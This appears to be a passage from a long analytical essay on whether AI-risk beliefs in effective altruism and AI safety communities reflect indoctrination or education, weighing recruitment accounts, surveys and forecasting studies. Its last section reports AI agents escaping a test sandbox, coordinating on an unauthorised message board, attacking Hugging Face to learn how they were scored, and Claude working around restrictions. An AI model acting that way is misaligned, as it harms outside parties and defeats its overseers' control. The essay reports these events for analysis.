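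Ruth's defenders can say that she was an adult who went home to a university full of other opinions, but that defense doesn't apply to a 16-year-old who lives with believers for 12 days and has a large scholarship from the same donors. DiPaolo and Simpson count isolation as a means of credibility-prejudicing, and a residential camp isolates people more than a weekly class does, even if nobody intends it.

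Another Atlas participant, whom the magazine calls Alice, said an instructor took her aside on the last night to argue about the merits of sexism because he had learned she was a feminist. He set a timer and told her there was no pressure to stay once it rang, and by then she was crying. Two other men had also challenged her views during the camp, and she afterwards reduced her contact with the movement.

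Alice's dispute, though not about AI, shows how a rule that every belief is open to challenge can drive people out. Hassan defends that rule as a way to find radical moral truths. But Alice had to defend her equality at a party, while the instructor had nothing similar at stake. If people in her position leave, the discussion will feel open to those who remain.

Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, thought the ideas were interesting but left because she disliked feeling like a tool for recruiting others. The Centre for Effective Altruism had given the club money and put her in touch with mentors she found "proselytize-y".

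### People who took part

Personal accounts can show that something happens, but they are a poor guide to how often. Suppose 1,000 students take an introductory course and 50 feel manipulated. If one in five of those 50 writes about the course, and one in a hundred of the others does, readers will find about ten accounts of each kind. They might conclude that half the students felt manipulated, when only 5% did.

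Published complaints can also understate the problem. People who dislike a first session often stop coming, and nobody asks them why. Alice asked for a pseudonym because she had already faced a backlash for criticising the movement. So it isn't safe to assume that complaints either exaggerate the problem or understate it.

In August 2023, a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group published his reasons for leaving. He had heard a rumour that the group was a cult, but he took its introductory fellowship and loved it. Within three months the movement had flown him to a conference in San Francisco, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations, and then to a retreat. Almost everyone at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue and had no time to look anything up. He came home calling himself a longtermist who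 put AI safety first.

Several months later he reread criticisms of the movement and decided he had been fooled. He recalled that people had warmed to him when he said he cared about AI safety. They had never asked him to justify the belief, but once he had doubts, they expected him to justify those. The warmth suggests affective-conditioning, and the uneven burden of proof suggests credibility-prejudicing. Hearing the same conclusion from nearly everyone he met is close to repetition. His conversion sounds more like Nadia's than Ruth's.

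He also admitted treating others similarly. At the end of a course he led, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He encouraged them to apply for conferences and advanced programmes. He didn't tell the other three, who had said climate change or global health, that they were wrong, but he didn't follow up with them.

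Parts of his account count against simple indoctrination. A retreat he organised for students from four universities convinced none of them to take effective altruism seriously. He suspected that he was overestimating the influence of facilitators, because the people who stay often arrive with a similar outlook. The students he knew who hadn't settled on AI safety were mostly already committed to animal welfare or had a strong background in biology, so people who arrived with their own cause or expertise seem to have been harder to persuade.

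Many members took the criticism well. One established member replied that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk, and worried that he would think differently if he had been around different people. He pointed out that organisers can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than they can count people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, said that its staff had deliberately created an intense atmosphere to make people more open to new ideas. The staff used it to teach ways of thinking rather than conclusions, and the former colleague was alarmed to hear that student retreats were using a similar atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

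Theo Hawking made a related complaint in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022). Hawking had read much of the Sequences before university and was an obvious recruit, but found the local group's eager friendliness off-putting. Some organisers introduced effective altruism from prepared scripts and kept notes on students in a contact database without asking them. One organiser admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new student into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make them.

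A friend of Hawking's took the introductory course at another university. In the first session, the organisers invited criticism and the friend offered some. They thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and then built the following sessions on the claims he had questioned. This is a case of tacit deterrence, and it shows that a rule about thanking people for objections isn't enough, because students soon notice whether an objection changes anything.

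Hawking worried more about which students stay. A student who wants a purpose and likes the group may accept the arguments quickly, while a more sceptical student takes months or stops coming. If organisers measure success by the number of highly engaged members, they will spend their time on the quick converts, who will then run next year's group. Over several years, the movement could lose many of the people best able to correct it, even if every organiser behaved well.

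Replies to *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* were mixed. A Cambridge organiser who had worked with groups there since 2015 agreed with much of it. The organiser's colleagues at a freshers' fair had overheard about ten groups of students calling effective altruism a cult, out of some 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed. Some outsiders thought the free books by prominent members looked like doctrine, and someone in London had compared them to free Bibles. A Boston organiser said their group lent books instead. Another commenter saw no reason to take much notice of 18-year-olds who had glanced at a stall. The same commenter pointed out that Hawking had invented his sceptical student, and said one could just as easily invent a sceptic who found the movement attractive.

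The most useful disagreement came from James, an organiser at the Global Challenges Project, which did outreach to students. He accepted that groups often concentrated on people who already agreed, but doubted that they did so to meet a target. He thought most student organisers were busy and disorganised, and found it easier to talk to people who agreed with them. If he was right, changing the target wouldn't help much, and organisers would instead need more time or someone whose job was to talk to doubters.

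James also said that at university he had felt distant from friends who didn't seem to notice how much was wrong with the world, and that meeting people in the movement who took responsibility for improving it had inspired him. He then tried to convert others, argued badly and couldn't understand why they didn't agree. He now tells organisers that it isn't their job to make anyone an effective altruist. His gratitude and his account of his mistakes are both believable, and they show how a sincere person can pressure others without meaning to.

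Insiders have also worried about people who believe too easily. According to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, some reading group members skim the texts, or notice that they are confused, but still leave believing the conclusions. Their beliefs are then poorly justified, but this doesn't show that the organisers did anything wrong, since plenty of biology students do the same.

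Confusion about AI risk seems to persist among people in paid research fellowships. *If you don't feel deeply confused about AGI risk* draws on one-to-one conversations with roughly 75 fellows from five programmes, most of them working on AI governance. Some fellows drifted towards basic questions, such as how hard alignment really is. It is reassuring that fellows still ask and that the writer, an insider, treats deep confusion as appropriate, though it would be more reassuring if fellows asked in front of the mentors who write their references.

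### What has changed since

Organisers have changed some of the things these writers complained about. The Centre for Effective Altruism has put stronger critics on its optional reading list, and BlueDot Impact has added a lesson on objections. Some AI safety groups now operate separately from effective altruism, as the Cambridge organiser and several people who replied to the former Columbia president had recommended. A student who joins an AI safety club knows what it is about, which answers part of the "bait-and-switch" complaint. But she will meet fewer people who think malaria matters more than AI risk, which worried one commenter on the Columbia account.

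The pull towards AI has probably grown stronger. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a recent retreat that was almost entirely about technical AI safety and AI policy, where participants seemed surprised to hear that some charities work. Its writer remembered retreats before 2023 as very different. About two and a half years after Hawking's essay, a newcomer commented that the "hive mentality" and the heavy emphasis on AI safety and students remained.

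Attitudes to recruitment have changed less than reading lists. In the winter before 34th Street Magazine published its 2026 article, Hassan asked for advice on the movement's forum, and one person praised student groups as a way to create "value-aligned, high-agency kids". A single comment doesn't represent the whole movement, but this one reflects the attitude that Lin had disliked, which is clearly not a neutral interest in helping students think.

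### Groups that became coercive

A few groups connected with the rationalist community have done much worse things than any reading group in these accounts. The most notorious are the Zizians, whose associates police have linked to several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. The group had turned against the main rationalist organisations years earlier, and in 2019 police arrested four people at a protest against one organisation's retreat. In a 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan wrote about rationalist groups that became coercive.

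It would be unfair to judge Ruth's course by such groups. A coercive group typically controls where its members live, whom they see or how they support themselves, so a member who leaves can lose housing, friends and income at once. If Ruth left the course, she would lose a weekly discussion. A critic comparing the two has to show that the course does some of the same things, and a shared vocabulary or favourite website doesn't show that.

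Still, leaving gradually becomes harder. Ratnam lives in a house for people who work on AI safety, and Transformer describes researchers who live with, work with and date people from the same circles. This is common among young professionals in many fields and isn't coercive. But a resident who stopped believing in AI risk might have awkward conversations at work, at home and with her partner. She would find it easier to change her mind if at least one of these parts of her life didn't depend on the belief.

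### The same questions for sceptics

People who reject claims about AI risk, or think such concerns distract from more urgent problems, also have reading groups, favourite texts and mentors. Reporters and former members have written much less about their communities, perhaps because these have less money and recruit less actively.

Three critical technology scholars describe in *Abstracted Away* (2026) how they felt alienated from computational AI research and looked for "intellectually safe environments". They found mentors with similar experiences and a sympathetic community at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. One of them volunteered to lead a session on a paper by Timnit Gebru and Torres, which traces the pursuit of AGI to eugenics and a bundle of related ideologies that includes effective altruism. Afterwards the three walked to their desks together and wondered why the session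 had felt so good.

An effective altruist's memoir could easily include this scene, in which people who felt out of place find friends, a sense of purpose and a text that explains their unease. People who meet hostility elsewhere may need a friendly setting before they can think clearly, but the good feeling isn't evidence for or against the paper. A visitor would want to know whether anyone disputed the paper and how the others reacted.

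The interview with Hendrix contains a more direct example. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue that included Ahmed's paper, said of the rival vision of the future that "it's so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong". A student who heard this from a respected teacher would learn that considering the alternative is a waste of time, which comes close to Ranalli's epistemically insulating content. Metcalf was talking about a utopia in which people leave their biological bodies behind, though, and a student might not notice that someone can dismiss that utopia and still take the danger from AI seriously.

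Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, asked contributors to review one another because earlier reviewers at computing venues had told some of them that their papers were too negative about the community or generalised too much. The editors saw this as pressure not to discuss power. If they were right, mainstream computer science was deterring criticism of itself. But some of the earlier reviewers may also have been right that a paper overgeneralised, and a friendly reviewer would be less likely to catch that.

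Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that ethics researchers are nearly as likely as safety researchers to collaborate within their own camp. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within the same camp rose to over 80% for both groups. Anyone who distrusts safety researchers for keeping to their own camp has almost as much reason to distrust their critics.

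Mainstream machine learning has its own uniformity. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* draws on interviews with key figures to describe a "deep learning monoculture" in AI research, and links it to the field's reliance on benchmarks, standard tests that rank systems by score. Benchmarks protect against wishful thinking because a method either scores well or doesn't. But researchers who compete on them may come to regard questions that have no benchmark, such as the chance of human extinction, as unserious.

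Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Some of that suspicion was deserved, since writers on LessWrong had made confident claims with little support. But a doctoral student who picked it up from her supervisor would have adopted the supervisor's judgement of the researchers before reading any of the arguments, which is how credibility-prejudicing works. This is probably happening less now because the subject is so popular with students.

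Individual sceptics can have personal reasons for their views too. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one long-standing doubter admitted that his ego might make him reluctant to accept that he had been wrong. But he also didn't think there was clear evidence that the AI safety movement had changed the course of AI for the better, and he said films had spread the fear of intelligent machines decades before the movement existed. Believers still have to answer these arguments, whether or not his ego influences his views.

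## Experiments and surveys on how AI risk beliefs form and change

Researchers can't rerun a believer's life among different people to see whether she would still fear AI, but they can present the arguments to outsiders without involving them in the group, have believers and sceptics argue for months, and ask people who never joined these communities what they think. Each kind of study could support either the communities' critics or their defenders.

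| Study | Result that would suggest indoctrination | Result that would suggest education |
|---|---|---|
| Give outsiders a randomly chosen text | A frightening story works better than a careful argument, or no text works without a group | A careful argument moves readers more than an irrelevant article does |
| Survey an audience before and after a talk | Almost everyone becomes more worried, including people who already know the subject | People move in both directions, depending on what they learned |
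| Have believers and sceptics argue for months | Only the believers refuse to move, or they can't state the other side's case | Both sides can state the other's case and say what would change their minds |
| Ask the same people again after new evidence | Believers' estimates only ever go one way | Estimates go up and down with the evidence |
| Survey AI researchers in general | Hardly anyone outside the programmes is worried | Many people outside are worried, for reasons of their own |

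These results would make one account more likely than the other but would not prove it, because a skilled indoctrinator could train students to recite the critics' case, and a good teacher can still have stubborn students.

### Reading without the group

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried the first kind of study on people who already understood the technology. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Survey software then gave each of them one of four short readings at random, and they rated the statements again:

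- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, on why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

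Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no reading clearly had more effect than another. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some gave reasons for resisting what they had read. One objected to extrapolating from graphs, because the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics.

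The experiment was too small to support a critic who says the arguments do little without the friends and the retreats. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The readings took less than five minutes, and most of the participants were researchers who had probably formed a view of AI already. Schwitzgebel and colleagues' students, who did change their minds about meat, had a 50-minute discussion as well as an article. The result doesn't help the critic much in any case, because the emotional scenario had no clear advantage over the sober argument.

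Field also found that people who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Field asked participants how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew this idea fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. Of the participants familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

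Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety research. That may be right, but it is just as plausible that people read about AI safety because they are already worried, or that they learn the vocabulary and the worry from the same group. People who can define transubstantiation are also more likely than others to be Catholic, but this isn't evidence that the doctrine is true.

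Some of the gap may also come from the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample (about 9%). Most came from ERA, the AI safety research fellowship in Cambridge on which Field did the study. About 25 participants knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them thought we could always turn an AI off. If all ten safety researchers were among the 25 and none of them thought this, then four of the other 15 did, or 27%. The gap would then shrink from 26 percentage points to about 14, and the remaining gap would be based on very few people.

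### An hour at Harvard

A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), reports what members of the general public thought before and after an event at Harvard, without a comparison group. At the event, in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

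About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and six went down. Another 40 people answered the first survey but couldn't be matched to the second. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people was just over four points instead of 6.4.

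| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Both accounts predict that newcomers will move the most, since they have the most to learn and are perhaps the easiest to sway. How worried people were before and after the event is therefore more interesting than how much they moved. Beforehand, people who had read a great deal about AI risk were about as worried as people who had read a little. After an hour with a persuasive speaker, people who knew less tended to be more worried than people who knew more.

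This looks like the overconfidence in the worked example about Ruth, where a course was informative but moved her further than it should have. The newcomers also became much surer of their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs, but an indoctrinated audience would feel surer too, so rising confidence can't be used to tell indoctrination from real updating.

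Kestin deserves credit for putting counterarguments to the speaker, and two of the ten self-described experts became less worried. With so few experts, that could easily be chance. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and they started out far more worried than AI researchers are. Soares, the speaker, is also a co-author of the study and runs an institute that exists to spread this concern. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits, as well as the possibility that people felt some pressure to give a higher number after the talk.

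An eight-week course that used the same two surveys would have a bigger problem with missing answers, because students who dislike the course can drop out before the second survey. If 40 of 100 students leave and the remaining 60 are more worried than they were, the course may have persuaded people, or the students it didn't persuade may have left. The organisers would need to survey those 40 as well.

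### Months of argument between believers and sceptics

If programmes produce closed minds, their graduates should do badly in long arguments with capable opponents. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists in a particular danger, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. For four months they had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group changed the other's views much.

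Some of the results reflect badly on the people who were very worried about AI. They made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were, a mistake someone might well make if their friends and colleagues all fear AI. Karger and colleagues think it makes more sense that participants barely changed their views if they looked for confirming evidence as the prospect of being proved wrong grew more distant. That explanation also covers the sceptics, who changed their views very little too.

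The Institute then tried again with fewer people and more time for each. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

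According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median believer's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% during the collaboration, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecast.

Odds are a fairer measure of how far each group moved than percentage points, because a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can hardly move five points without abandoning her whole view. In percentage points, the believers moved 250 times as far as the sceptics. In odds, the believers' estimate fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by about a fifth. The two groups moved slightly closer, but the believers' estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

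The superforecasters also held to their views, so the believers' refusal to change theirs isn't enough to single them out as indoctrinated. A critic who wants to use this result against the believers has to find something that only they did. The believers did spend less time on the project, although many of them may have already known the arguments. Both groups understood the other side well enough to summarise its arguments well, although one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the believers' first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

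Scientists in other fields are not much easier to persuade. In *adversarial collaborations*, researchers with rival theories design a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what such researchers said when asked whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. One researcher objected that scientists' prior opinions were irrelevant to science. These researchers also had new data to look at, unlike the people arguing about the year 2100.

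### Why they didn't converge

The two groups agreed on more than their forecasts suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at most economically important mental work by 2100. The believers put a 40% chance on AI doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, and the sceptics put 30%. Severe harm could mean extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. The groups disagreed mostly about how soon and how suddenly AI would have such effects. The believers' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

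*Why They Disagree* comes to a similar conclusion from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Its 2026 version compares thousands of pairs of arguments for and against existential risk. The speakers mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. Optimists and pessimists relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts and values. One might expect an indoctrinated group to lean more on values or to have its own version of the facts, but the pessimists did neither, at least in public.

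The believers in the 2023 project were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, and they started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. These look like the standards of reasoning whose origins DiPaolo and Simpson would want to trace. A member of LessWrong may well have learned there to take long arguments seriously, and a superforecaster may have learned from tournaments to bet on things staying the same, because that bet usually wins.

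Readers of the Forum argued about this difference too. One suggested that believers need long arguments because they are predicting a break with history. Another thought this was no excuse. He wrote that if a long argument can't move intelligent people with a good record of prediction, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. He added that believers have more to lose by giving up their belief, because if they are right they may be some of the most important people who ever lived. Owen, the invented student who wanted a purpose, has this motive. People on the forum discussed the claim, though it was harsh and many of them were believers.

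The project's list of events that would change people's minds is its most useful part for judging the charge of indoctrination. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said real demonstrations would move them more than theory had. The believers said they would worry less if years of progress went by and nobody found such abilities.

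These believers weren't "sticky" in Raimondi's sense, because they named in advance a test result that would reassure them, though they didn't expect it to reassure them very much. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Both groups also thought it would be very informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds. That can be sensible if the peers are well informed, but a group in which everyone waits for everyone else may change slowly.

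### Whether forecasts follow events

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that by mid-2025 both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

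Believers can fairly say that they were less surprised, but not that this shows their fear of extinction is justified. Over the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and people who forecast well in the short run were no more or less worried about the long run.

Forecasters seem to respond to what AI systems can do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares a panel's answers from mid-2025 with those from April and May 2026 on how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the two groups halved in nine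 months, while the public's answers barely changed.

The question was how much AI would matter, not how dangerous it would be, and most people on the panel expected its effects on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. But events brought these two groups closer together, which four months of argument had not done. Superforecasters now also expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do, in 2047 rather than 2050, assuming it comes this century. These forecasts use a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

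Prominent believers have revised their forecasts in both directions. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, pushed back their dates for AGI during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), forecasters promise regular revisions as evidence comes in and say that the latest slightly shortened their timelines. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed his own predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that he had underestimated the pace of progress, that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more, and that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

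People who publish estimates, check them and revise them in both directions aren't behaving like dogmatists. But most of these revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive. A believer could change her date for AGI every three months without reconsidering whether it would be dangerous, just as someone might keep revising the date of the Second Coming. It would be more reassuring if the same people published their estimates of the danger as often, with reasons for lowering them as well as raising them.

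Sceptics close to the community sometimes disagree less than expected. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo argued with Ege Erdil, whose sceptical writing appears on BlueDot's optional list. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. They did disagree about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem to be nice, and about timing. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Someone who knows Erdil from reading lists as a representative of the sceptics might not realise how worried a sceptic can be.

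### Worry among people who never took a course

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the rationalist writer Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

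Student fellowships probably didn't persuade most of these people, which is evidence against the claim that people believe in AI risk only because of a programme. But the survey has limits. Katja Grace, who led it, belongs to the community, although she also wrote one of the best-known critiques of the argument for AI risk. Researchers who care about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Answers also depend on the wording and the year. In 2023, a larger survey by Grace and colleagues asked about the danger in several ways, and Kestin and Soares report that the median answer to one version was only 5%.

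A researcher who answers 10% may not have thought about the question for long. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views, but their concern is then fairly mild.

Hinton and Bengio are the most famous researchers to have explained how they changed their minds about AI risk. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He has pointed out that many copies of a digital system can share what each has learned, which people can't do. Bengio has written that he had known about the arguments for years without taking them seriously enough, and that ChatGPT made him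 think human-level AI could come much sooner. He has also described how hard it was to accept that his life's work might be dangerous.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio needed a facilitator to tell him what AI could do or stood to gain much from the conclusion. They changed their minds because of what AI systems had started to do, as we would hope if the evidence persuaded them. But they weren't completely independent of the communities. Bengio had met the arguments before the evidence persuaded him, and some of those arguments came from people such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Ruth should still count both men as competent people who looked at the same case and found it convincing, which is a useful check on her group even if they didn't develop the case entirely on their own.

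Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but he doesn't share their concern about AI risk. According to Field, he thinks the chance of catastrophe is effectively zero. All three worked on the same technology for decades and know it about as well as anyone, so their disagreement shows that expertise in AI alone doesn't determine whether someone believes AI poses a serious risk.

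### What the public is afraid of

Public worry about AI lends less support to beliefs about AI risk than it may seem to. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in June 2026 about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% said they were more concerned than excited and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned, but the question didn't mention extinction.

When people choose from a list of AI dangers, they mostly choose ones other than AI acting by itself. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for its Public Record survey. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), 64% worried about losing jobs to AI and 56% about people becoming unable to think without it. Many more worried about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI acting by itself. But Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society,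 told Wiblin in an interview that the public also fears AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. So some people outside the communities share this fear with the believers, but a poll on general "concern" about AI will greatly overstate how many.

Experts are much more optimistic than the public about most of AI's effects. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Many researchers apparently expect AI to cure diseases and still give extinction a 10% chance. Their optimism about AI's other effects would be odd if they had simply absorbed a general pessimism from their colleagues.

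### Staff and public at Anthropic

In Anthropic's August 2026 surveys, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked the company's staff and American adults many of the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults surveyed had similar views of what AI can do now.

Among staff, 91% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The researchers conclude that the two groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the economy. Among people who use AI at work,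 59% of staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public.

Anthropic's staff apparently don't have a distorted picture of what AI can do today, so a critic can't use one as evidence that the company taught them to see things that aren't there. The critic would have a stronger case if staff who joined without strong views came to expect more from AI each year without being able to say why, but one survey can't show how anyone's views developed. Selection is the obvious rival explanation for their expectations, because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the founders built the company around the fear that AI could end humanity, and effective altruists are still among the staff.

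These questions were about abilities and the economy, so they don't show how many staff fear a catastrophe. Staff may also know things that outsiders don't. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, relays an Axios report, based on conversations with more than two dozen people, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Outsiders can't examine the models to check this testimony, which comes from people who may have been worried before they saw them.

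### When AI agents broke out of tests

Since July 2026, outsiders have had some evidence of their own. That month, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when some of them broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company described the impact as minimal.

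A person can learn about these events without joining anything or accepting a long argument. Hugging Face would have had intruders on its systems whether or not LessWrong existed. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, which is evidence against some cynics' view that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. METR has roots in the AI safety community, so Ruth might want to see whether investigators from elsewhere agree with its account of why the agents carried out the attack.

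The attack bears on both steps of the usual argument for AI risk. Agents carried out a long series of actions nobody had asked for, as the first step predicts. They also seem to have been pursuing a good score by means their developers didn't want, the kind of failure supporters cite for the second step. But what they did was far less serious than causing extinction. The agents broke into a company to find out how their work would be marked. People discovered what they had done, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents aimed to take over anything or could have resisted being switched off for long.

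This is close to the kind of demonstration that the sceptics in 2023 said would change their views, although they had asked about abilities like self-copying and avoiding shutdown. How much it should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on their initial estimate. Suppose, generously, that such an attack is ten times as likely if AI is on course to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who began at 10% should now be at about 53%. The median sceptic from 2023, who ended the project at 0.12%, should be at about 1.2%. They would still disagree widely, even though both had responded correctly to the same event.

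The incidents also make it harder to study how the programmes affect beliefs. A student who took a course this autumn and became more worried may have been persuaded by the facilitator or by the news. Before-and-after surveys can't separate these effects without a comparison group that read the same news but didn't take the course.
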